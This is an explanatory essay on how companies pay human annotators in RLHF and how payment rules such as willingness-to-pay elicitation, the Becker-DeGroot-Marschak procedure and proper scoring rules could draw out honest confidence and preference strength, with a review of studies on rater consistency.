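# Paying alignment annotators to report honest confidence and preference strength

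## What preference raters report and what they are paid for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company pays people, called raters or annotators, to judge model outputs. It shows a rater a prompt and two candidate answers and asks which answer is better. Some companies also ask how much better the chosen answer is, or how sure the rater feels. Any report more detailed than "A" or "B" is a graded report. Graded reports could carry much more information than a choice if raters had a reason to give them honestly, but ordinary pay gives them very little reason to do so.

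### From two answers to a training signal

Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They sample two answers to the same prompt, preferably from that model or a closely related model, and a rater picks one of the answers. These choices are awkward to optimise directly, so engineers usually then fit a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score for any prompt and answer.

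The bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), sets it out as follows. Each answer has a hidden strength, choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

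where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Only the gap between them matters, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%.

Engineers then adjust the reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible. For each comparison they compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function in the formula above, and they adjust the model to reduce the average loss. If the model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.29 if the model scores the chosen answer 1.10 higher, and rises to 1.39 if it scores the rejected answer 1.10 higher.

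The loss on a single choice keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the size of the gap depends on how often raters disagree. If raters compare the same pair 100 times and choose A 75 times, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.75$, which is a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The standard method therefore infers something like preference strength from how often raters choose each answer, without asking them to report it.

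In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

Raters commonly report preference strength on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points and so allowed no tie. Lambert observes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, that almost everyone reduces these answers to chosen and rejected before training and stores the ratings separately. Researchers have proposed losses that do use the grades. Whether a grade is honest hardly matters unless the company uses it to train the model.

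### Who the raters are and how companies check them

Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the cost of one human preference at about a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a language model's judgement. AI feedback is the sensible thing for a new team to try first. People are still used where models are less reliable. Some pipelines send a set of hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias. If that is right, credible reports of how sure each person was would be valuable, because they bear on the noise in human data.

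Developers generally buy this work from data vendors, who manage a professional workforce. The developer and vendor first agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. Data then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a small contract as costing the developer roughly $500,000 over six weeks, with much of the early material thrown away for poor quality. It is harder to find out how much raters are paid and under what rule. Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It found that the format of the rating task was mostly well described, but that there was little on how companies select and train raters, and that recent work disclosed less than older work.

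Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a system that relies on an honour code or on laborious review by experts. Expert review is difficult when there is no agreed right answer. Suppose that 75% of careful people would choose A on some pair, and that the expert is one of them. A careful rater will agree with the expert 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), and a rater who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. Telling the two raters apart takes a lot of checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that on three of four public preference datasets, an employer would have to inspect between 100 and 500 judgements per rater to bring the error rate down to a reasonable level, even with the best possible test. That is 10% to 50% of a week's output for a rater who produces a thousand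 judgements a week.

Employers can also compare raters with each other. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that raw agreement overstates reliability because two raters who both favour one label will often match by chance. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance, but a low score can still come from vague instructions, poor training, or a question on which people really do differ.

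Liu, Wang and colleagues propose comparing raters with themselves rather than with each other, by showing them the same pair of responses twice. This keeps differences in taste from affecting the check, but it relies on their assumption that careless raters choose at random. A careless rater who always picks the longer response would be consistent and pass.

That leaves gold questions, which the employer already knows the answers to and mixes in with the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and looks like ordinary work. They tested this with 90 raters on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants, using two kinds of check. Some were ordinary-looking comparisons on which a reward model was almost certain, and others contained an open instruction, such as to select the first option. Raters who passed the ordinary-looking checks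 did better on the remaining items than raters who failed them, and this gap was larger than the one for the open instructions. The ordinary-looking checks are therefore the better filter, but comparing raters who passed with raters who failed is weak evidence that the checks made anyone work harder. Such questions can expose a careless rater, but they have a more basic limit for graded reports, because when the answers are nearly certain, 75% is almost never the right thing to report.

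### What "75%" might mean

Suppose a rater has read the guidelines and two answers, A and B, and is privately 75% sure that A is better. That 75% could mean different things. It could be the chance that A is the right choice under the company's guidelines, meaning the one a careful expert with plenty of time would choose. It could be a forecast that 75% of comparable raters would choose A. Or the rater may be using a percentage slider to say that A is much better than B, which is preference strength and is not directly related to how sure the rater is.

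These quantities often move together, but they don't have to. Suppose the prompt is a history question, B contains a wrong date, and the guidelines put factual accuracy first. A rater who looks up the date is 99% sure that A is right. If B reads more smoothly and few others check the date, perhaps 40% of raters choose A. If the date was incidental, the user loses almost nothing by getting B. Now suppose the answers give different doses of a drug. The rater may be only 55% sure which dose is correct but certain that the difference matters enormously.

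On questions of value, the guidelines may not give a verdict for a rater to be confident about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", where one group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith and another wants a secular one. A rater can strongly prefer one reply while knowing that half the population would choose the other. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences among chatbot answers varied widely within every country. In the dataset they released, at least ten raters judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, which is enough to roughly estimate the share of people who would choose each answer. That share would not give the probability that a choice is correct, because many of these prompts have no correct choice.

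The Bradley-Terry model combines two of these quantities by assumption when it converts the share of choices into a difference in score. If 99% of raters choose A because B has a visible typing error, the fitted gap is about 4.60. If 55% pick the correct drug dose, the gap is 0.20. By this measure, the typing error is more than twenty times as important as the dose. The score measures how reliably people can see a difference at least as much as how much the difference is worth.

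The same formula gives a gap of 1.10 if 75% is a choice probability, but a rater's private 75% is a belief. If a hundred raters saw the same evidence and each came away 75% sure of A, they would all honestly click A when asked for their best guess, and nothing in those clicks would keep the gap at 1.10. Clicks reproduce the 75% only when raters' impressions of the pair differ from one another in the right proportion. The best argument for asking raters about their confidence is that honest choices can lose this information entirely.

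### Ways for a report to go wrong

A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a rater who wants the most pay does best by reporting honestly. Economists also apply the term to effort, as Liu, Cai and colleagues do. In their model, a company chooses a contract knowing that the rater will then choose the level of care that best balances pay against effort. A contract can be incentive-compatible in this sense even if nobody asks the rater for a probability.

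The most familiar failure is too little effort, where the rater skims or does not read at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who judges some fraction of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful people choose A 75% of the time and the rater is careful on 80% of items, A receives 70% of the clicks and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to about 0.85, just as it would if the preference for A were weaker.

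Dishonest reporting is a different problem, because the rater has done the work. A rater who is 75% confident might enter 99% because the vendor seems to like decisive people, or 50% to avoid blame. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook, lists strategic annotation, fatigue and the influence of context among the reasons why observed choices may not reveal preferences.

Honest raters can still be miscalibrated. A rater is calibrated if, for example, about 75% of the judgements they give 75% confidence turn out right. Someone who sincerely reports 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time is honest but overconfident, and paying them for honesty would still produce a report of 90%. Feedback might improve their calibration over time, or an employer with enough questions whose answers are known could learn to treat this rater's 90% as 75%.

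These failures are hard to distinguish by looking at a rater's record. A rater who reports 90% confidence but is correct 75% of the time could be overconfident or could be exaggerating for money, and only the exaggeration should respond to a change in the payment rule. Good calibration does not prove effort either. A rater who flips a coin to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and reports 50% confidence every time, is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information.

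### What ordinary pay rewards

Suppose a company pays raters a dollar per comparison. A rater who spends five minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and one who spends thirty seconds earns $120. Per-item pay rewards speed, and it doesn't depend on which answer the rater picks or what confidence the rater states. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but adds no reward for care, since a rater earns the same for an hour of careful reading as for an hour of idle clicking.

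Neither scheme gives a rater a financial reason to lie about confidence or to report it honestly, because the rater earns the same dollar for entering 50%, 75% or 99%. Working out whether one is 75% or 85% sure takes thought, while leaving the slider where it started takes none. When the pay is equal, that small difference in effort is enough to favour leaving the slider alone. Many raters are conscientious and will answer properly anyway, but the company is then relying on their conscience.

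A bonus for passing a quality check encourages effort, but if the pass mark is fixed, a rater who expects to pass comfortably can ease off until the margin is thin. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that, as a result, the company's shortfall from an ideal in which it could see effort directly shrinks slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ in the number $n$ of checked items. If pay instead rises linearly with the average check result, the shortfall shrinks as $1/n$, and no contract improves on that rate.

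Both contracts pay raters for matching someone else's choice, regardless of how strongly they prefer it or how sure they are. Suppose a rater earns a dollar for agreeing with an expert who follows the guidelines without error. A rater who is 75% sure that A is better expects 75 cents from clicking A and 25 cents from clicking B, so they click A, as would a rater who was 51% or 99% sure. What they report on the slider still doesn't affect their pay. Proper scoring rules make pay depend on the stated probability when the answer is known, and peer prediction tries to do the same using other raters' reports. The simple bonus also can't ensure that raters choose honestly if they don't trust the expert. If B is the longer answer, and the rater suspects that the expert likes long answers and has a 60% chance of choosing B, they expect 60 cents from clicking B and 40 cents from clicking A, even if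 they think A is better.

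## Asking for strength in money, and whether raters have a stable strength to report

A choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask raters to state this strength in dollars. The rater chooses the better answer, then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay and have long used it to value things that have no market price.

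### Why choices alone can pick the wrong model

Suppose a developer must choose between two language models after testing them on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Raters who compare the answers prompt by prompt give B two wins and A one. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical fix is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, so A is ahead by 100 to 0.4. A method that only counts wins will still favour B, because the list of wins doesn't include those values.

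Whitfill and Slocum prove this formally. Data are ordinal if they record only which answer is better, and cardinal if they also record by how much. No algorithm using only ordinal data, however much of it, can always pick the model that the developer would most prefer. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. For example, Model A might give the better answer to a medical question while Model B writes the better poem. Two developers could agree on both judgements, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their ordinal data are identical, so any algorithm must give them both the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

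The proof is sound, but it only rules out a guarantee. A developer who already knows that medical prompts matter more can weight them by hand. The theorem also assumes that choices are noiseless, so it leaves out the rates of disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model relies on. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain a single comparison of each pair, so nobody observes the rate. They add that the rate would mislead anyway, since a spelling fix and a medical fix can both win nearly every vote. The second reply is stronger because collecting more choices would not solve that problem.

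These trade-offs occur in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard way to train without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training traded higher loss on some prompts for lower loss on others, with no information about which prompts mattered.

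### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and collected valuations for over 25,000 pairs of answers. The prompts came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. The instructions defined a monetary valuation as the most the rater would be happy to spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. For some items, raters instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The raters said that giving a valuation made each item take roughly 6% to 10% longer, which is a small increase if the valuations are meaningful.

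To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace the usual loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the amount a rater would pay to move from answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$, the loss for that item is

$$\left(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\right)^2$$

If a rater would pay $5 to get one answer instead of the other, the loss is zero when the answers' scores differ by 5 and 16 when they differ by 1 or 9. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss on a single choice, this loss penalises a gap that is too big. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a developer has amounts for every prompt and every pair of answers, maximising the average score will produce the most preferred model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same and that the reported amounts are true. They also derive a version of DPO that trains on the amounts directly.

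Raters differ in how much they value a dollar, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the best model unchanged. But they use a different constant for each rater, and each training item came from only one rater. If one rater saw mostly medical prompts and gave large amounts for good reason, the division would shrink the scores on those prompts relative to other raters' scores. The method is reasonable if the raters saw similar mixes of prompts and differed only in how they used the scale.

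On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted what raters would pay with about 56% less squared error than one trained with ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the amounts are not pure noise and that ordinal training doesn't already capture them, but it doesn't show that they are honest. A model trained on dollar amounts should predict them better than one that wasn't, and a habit such as entering more money for longer answers would be just as predictable as a real judgement of importance. In the showcase example of a high valuation, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was "#NAME?", which a spreadsheet displays when it can't read a formula, so the rater may have been responding to a data-handling error.

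The downstream results are encouraging but uneven. The cleanest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could say directly which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this test and expanded the one that looked promising, which probably inflated the result. In a second test, they took the true strengths from an existing reward model instead of from people, and training on strengths produced 50% more reward than training on choices. This shows how useful accurate strengths would be, but not whether people can supply them.

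For the third test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real CardinalPrefs data, with these results:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
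| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts does better where more is at stake and worse on style, as one would hope. But most of the differences are only a few points, reported without error bars, and they depend heavily on how strongly training holds the new model close to the old one. Under a much weaker constraint, the lead on the measure weighted by willingness to pay grew from 4 points to 28. Under a stronger one, both methods picked the preferred answer only 34% of the time. Because this one setting matters so much, it is hard to say how large the benefit is.

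The raters earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreement. The sums they entered never came out of their pay, so a rater could have entered $50 for every pair, or $1, without paying anything. On a small set of shared items, the raters agreed about 67% of the time.

### What charging a real price would require

Economists can make an honest valuation a person's best strategy by using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) describe in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. A person states the most they would pay for a good, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the stated amount is at least the drawn price, the person must buy the good at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep their money and don't get the good.

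Suppose someone bids $3 for a good that is worth $2 to them. If the drawn price is $2.50, they have to buy at that price and lose 50 cents. If they bid $1 instead and the drawn price is $1.50, they miss the chance to gain 50 cents by buying the good. A bid of exactly $2 avoids both mistakes, because they buy at any price up to $2 and at no price above it. The bid determines whether they buy but doesn't affect the price, so they can't get a lower price by bidding less.

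Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting the same procedure as a long list of choices between, for example, a cheeseburger and an amount of money that rises from $0.01 to $20 in one-cent steps. The person names the amount at which they would switch to the money. The experimenter then picks one choice from the list at random and gives the person the option they chose. If lying about the switching point changes what they receive, they get the option they like less.

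This presentation shows why the procedure doesn't carry over to preference raters. It works because the person wants both the cheeseburger and the money, and takes one of them home. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question about a tax form has no use for either answer, and has already read both, so there is nothing left to sell. A sensible rater would take one cent over the better answer. If the company ran the procedure properly, the honest bid would be about zero for both the spelling fix and the medical error. The procedure would be incentive-compatible but would yield no information about which improvement matters.

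Changing what the rater buys doesn't obviously help. If the rater's money sends the better answer to the stranger, the bid measures the rater's generosity as well as the quality of the answer. A company could run the procedure with people who need the answers themselves, such as subscribers choosing between two drafts of their own cover letters, as long as they hadn't already read both drafts in full. That would give real valuations, but they would be the users' own and would depend on their incomes and circumstances. The preference in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem belongs to the developer, who may care a great deal about an error that the user wouldn't pay to fix because the user doesn't recognize it.

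### Whether stated amounts are close enough

Whitfill and Slocum accept that real payment would be ideal but is difficult to arrange for language models. They argue that hypothetical valuations usually don't differ very much from real ones, citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, which collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real valuations was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, because a few studies found much larger overstatement, in one case by a factor of 25.

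Later reviews disagree about the size of the gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of 21% for consumer goods, while *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at about a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that asking people directly, as Whitfill and Slocum did, was more accurate than inferring valuations from choices among products.

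A uniform overstatement would be harmless for training a language model, because if every rater doubled every amount, the best model would still be the best. But the overstatement appears to grow with the amount. In the simplest regression that Murphy and colleagues ran, a stated $7.18 corresponds to a real $3.89, and a stated $26.55 corresponds to a real $10.24. Suppose a developer has to choose between one improvement of the larger kind and three of the smaller kind. The stated amounts favor the single large improvement, $26.55 to $21.54, while the real amounts favor the three small ones, $11.67 to $10.24. The regression compares different goods in different studies, so it isn't suitable for correcting a particular rater's numbers, but it shows how an uneven bias can reverse the trade-off that the amounts are meant to settle. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more overstatement for more valuable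 products.

Dividing by each rater's standard deviation removes part of this bias. In an addendum to the work of Murphy and colleagues, Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) found that the standard deviation of real valuations was on average about 0.6 times that of hypothetical ones. If every rater stretched the scale by a constant factor, the division would undo it. But the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.51 across comparisons, and dividing by a constant can't undo stretching that increases with the amount.

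The reply that stated and real amounts are close is therefore fair for ordinary goods at low prices, but it doesn't apply here. The studies compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay for things they can get. For a stranger's tax question, there is hardly any real payment to compare with the stated amount. Raters who enter $6 are presumably imagining that they had asked the question, or estimating how much the difference would matter to the person who did. Their figure may well be more useful to a developer than their own willingness to pay, but it is an opinion about importance expressed in dollars, and studies of strawberries or hunting permits can't show whether it is accurate.

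### Whether there is a settled strength to report

All of this assumes that raters have a preference strength in mind before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person's answers a few months apart may be only weakly related. Psychologists have found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues think both happen when raters judge chatbots, especially on questions about values.

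In PRISM, a public dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, some raters scored nearly the same response twice. Their two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such cases. One rater saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because such a reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

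Of the 136 inconsistent cases, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these reflected no preference at all, 14 a preference made up on the spot, 4 a mistake in doing the task, and 1 a real but unsettled view. They picked these cases because the scores disagreed, so the counts don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. In about 80% of the near-identical cases, the scores were within 15 points of each other. The sorting also relied on judging whether the content could support a preference, which seems right for "Hello" but is more debatable for other prompts.

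Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. Raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to 16.7% of paraphrased pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency skews the data in a particular direction. Some of the difference in average scores may just be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

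These are scores for single items, and comparisons are probably steadier. The rater who gave "Hello" three different scores might still pick the friendlier of two greetings every time. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference, provided the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently and not from the order of the answers. But the reports of strength that Whitfill and Slocum want to collect are more like scores than choices, because the rater has to place each one on a scale with few fixed points. The instability is therefore most worrying for these reports.

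*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold to their comparisons. Fifty paid participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant praised a swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. Wu concludes that raters construct preferences while answering.

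The experiment undermines only questions asked after the choice has left the screen. A rater who can defend the wrong answer a moment later could presumably put a price on it too. But participants made their original choices before any swap, and those choices could have been sensible. The page showed one answer with no label, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text to notice the swap. 40% of them showed some sign of awareness, and some may have noticed without objecting.

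The wording and setting of the question can also change the choice itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. They could reasonably judge each stretch by the points collected or by how good the driver's decisions were, given where the vehicle needs to go. These methods can disagree when a path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, because it can score more points than the other path despite worse decisions.

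Showing people one of these two measures next to each path, without telling them to use it, clearly moved their choices towards it. This held for both measures, with about 40 people per group. Training people to use a measure also worked, with ten people per group. Changing only the question did much less. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small shift towards counting points, with nine people per group, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Training in the decision-quality measure didn't carry over to a new game. When the researchers added random teleportation to the original game, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved choices in the intended direction.

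Everyone in these experiments had learned the same points system, so the interventions changed how people turned known values into a choice. People can have a preference and still answer differently under different instructions, because "which do you prefer?" has more than one reasonable meaning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction between these meanings mostly disappears when a chatbot gives a single answer, and expect it to matter more for long tasks with many steps.

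### What payment could change

Better incentives could fix carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists even among raters who pass attention checks, but a rater can pass an easy check and still not think hard about a greeting. The experiments on swaps, training and wording didn't compare pay schemes, so we don't know how much of the instability would remain if raters were paid to be consistent. Paying for consistency alone would be a mistake, since a rater could earn the bonus by always entering $5.

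Some apparent instability among raters could come from misunderstanding the payment procedure, and clearer instructions and practice would probably reduce it more than larger payments would. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, ran the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure on a card that participants could exchange for $2, and it still failed to recover that value. The answers looked like the shifting, frame-dependent preferences that psychologists describe, but Cason and Plott traced them to people misunderstanding the procedure. Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026), in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, report an experiment in which raising the highest possible price raised the average stated value of an item whose true value stayed fixed. Chatbot answers have no known value to check against, so an employer can't easily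 tell a confused rater from one whose preference really changed.

Paying for honesty doesn't restore a preference that has changed. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a common explanation that valuations follow the range of possible prices because the procedure briefly changes what people want. On that account, a participant can report honestly every time and still give a different number under each price range. A rater with no view about "Hello" is an even harder case, because no number is more honest for them than any other.

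A company could let raters say that they have no preference, and survey researchers find that adding such an option changes the results a great deal. But if the option pays as much as a considered judgement and takes less time, raters will use it too often, and if it pays less, those with no preference will invent one. The company could also show raters a small share of pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, to at least find out which raters' reported strengths are steady enough to use.

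A payment rule also cannot define "better". A developer who wants to know how much a difference matters to users should ask raters that directly and give worked examples, instead of asking what they would pay for an answer they don't need. The developer could go further and ask about a checkable event, such as whether a specialist would classify the error as dangerous. The rater would then report a probability, and an employer who learns the specialist's verdict can set the payments so that reporting an honest probability pays best.

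## Paying for calibrated confidence on questions with known answers

An employer who knows the right answer to a question, or will learn it later, can use a proper scoring rule to pay raters for honest confidence. The rule sets the payment for each stated probability so that raters expect to earn the most on average by stating what they actually believe. A rater who is 75% sure that answer A is better therefore has a reason to enter 75%. Glenn Brier published the best-known example in 1950 as a way to grade weather forecasts.

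### Why squaring the error makes honesty pay

A simpler scheme would pay the rater a share of a 50-cent bonus equal to the probability they gave to the right answer. A rater who enters 75% for A gets 37.5 cents if A is right and 12.5 cents if B is right. Each extra percentage point adds half a cent if A is right and removes half a cent if B is right. If the rater believes A is 75% likely, each extra point raises their expected pay, so their best report is 100%. The same is true for a rater who is only 51% sure, so this linear payment reveals only which answer a rater favors.

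Brier's rule pays 1 minus the squared error. Suppose the rater believes that A is right with probability $p$ and reports $q$. The error is $1-q$ if A is right and $q$ if it is wrong, so the expected score is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-q^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The rater's report affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and lowers expected pay otherwise. This works because the higher the report already is, the more a further increase risks and the less it can gain. Raising the report by one point adds an amount proportional to $1-q$ to the rater's pay if A is right and subtracts an amount proportional to $q$ if A is wrong. At a report of 75%, the possible loss is three times the possible gain, so a rater who thinks A is three times as likely as B has no reason to change the report.

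For a rater who is 75% sure of A, the two payments compare as follows:

| Report for A | Brier score if A is right | Brier score if B is right | Expected Brier score | Expected linear payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.500 |
| 65% | 0.8775 | 0.5775 | 0.8025 | 0.575 |
| 75% | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.9900 | 0.1900 | 0.7900 | 0.700 |
| 100% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7500 | 0.750 |

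With a 50-cent bonus, the honest report earns 40.6 cents on average, about 3 cents more than the 37.5 cents from reporting 50% or 100%. Reporting 65% instead of the honest figure costs the rater only half a cent. To make honesty worth a dollar more than a report of 50%, the employer would have to offer a bonus of $16 per question. A rater who reads nothing and leaves the slider at 50% also collects 37.5 cents, which is three quarters of the maximum bonus.

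The Brier rule gives raters a small reason to become calibrated as well as honest. Someone who sincerely reports 90% but is right 75% of the time earns about 1.1 cents less per question than they would by reporting 75%, and might eventually learn from that.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to the right answer, so the expected score is $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = p$. The usual loss for training a reward model is this score with the sign reversed, which is why the model's predicted probability settles at the frequency of the raters' choices. The rule is awkward for paying people because a report of 100% that turns out wrong scores minus infinity. An employer could restrict reports to between 1% and 99%, and rescale the scores to run from zero to 50 cents. The rule would then discourage exaggeration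 more than the Brier rule does, but discourage hedging less. A rater who is 75% sure would lose, on average, about 1.4 cents by reporting 50% and 6.5 cents by reporting 99%, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 cents under the Brier rule.

Both rules are designed for raters who care only about their average pay. Under the Brier rule, an honest report of 75% earns either 46.9 or 21.9 cents, while a report of 50% earns a certain 37.5 cents. A rater who dislikes risk will therefore report a number closer to 50%. If a rater values money by its square root, so that four times the bonus feels only twice as good, their best report is about 69%. Shah and Zhou (2014) argue in *Double or Nothing*, a paper on paying crowd workers, that risk hardly matters at this scale. Crowd workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average.

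Economists who don't want to rely on that argument can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of cents. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, the Brier score becomes the probability of winning. Our rater has an 81.25% chance of the prize with an honest report and a 75% chance with a report of 50% or 100%. Raters either win the prize or don't, so anyone who wants it should prefer the highest chance of winning, whatever they think about risk.

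### What people do when they see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. The researchers could not observe participants' true beliefs, so they told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10. The students then reported that chance on a slider and could win $8. All of them read that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but each group of about 60 received different information about how the payment worked.

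| What participants learned besides that honesty pays | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of how the computer decides who wins | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

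Showing people the exact incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and the average false report was about 17 points off. When the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the false reports in the group shown the exact incentives lay between the true chance and 50%. The group that saw no figures showed no such pull towards 50%.

The likely reason is that hedging seems to improve the odds of winning. If the true chance of red is 80%, lowering the report from 80% to 70% cuts the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The gain is three times the loss, but red is four times as likely as blue, so the overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. The calculator that did this arithmetic for people reduced false reports, but they remained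 well above the level of the group that saw no figures. Danz and colleagues found no sign that risk-averse people misreported more, so risk aversion, the problem the binarized rule solves, wasn't causing the errors.

They also removed the question about beliefs. They had 162 people choose from only the list of paired winning chances, and told them the probability that each half of the pair would count. Most people failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and tended to choose pairs with more equal odds instead.

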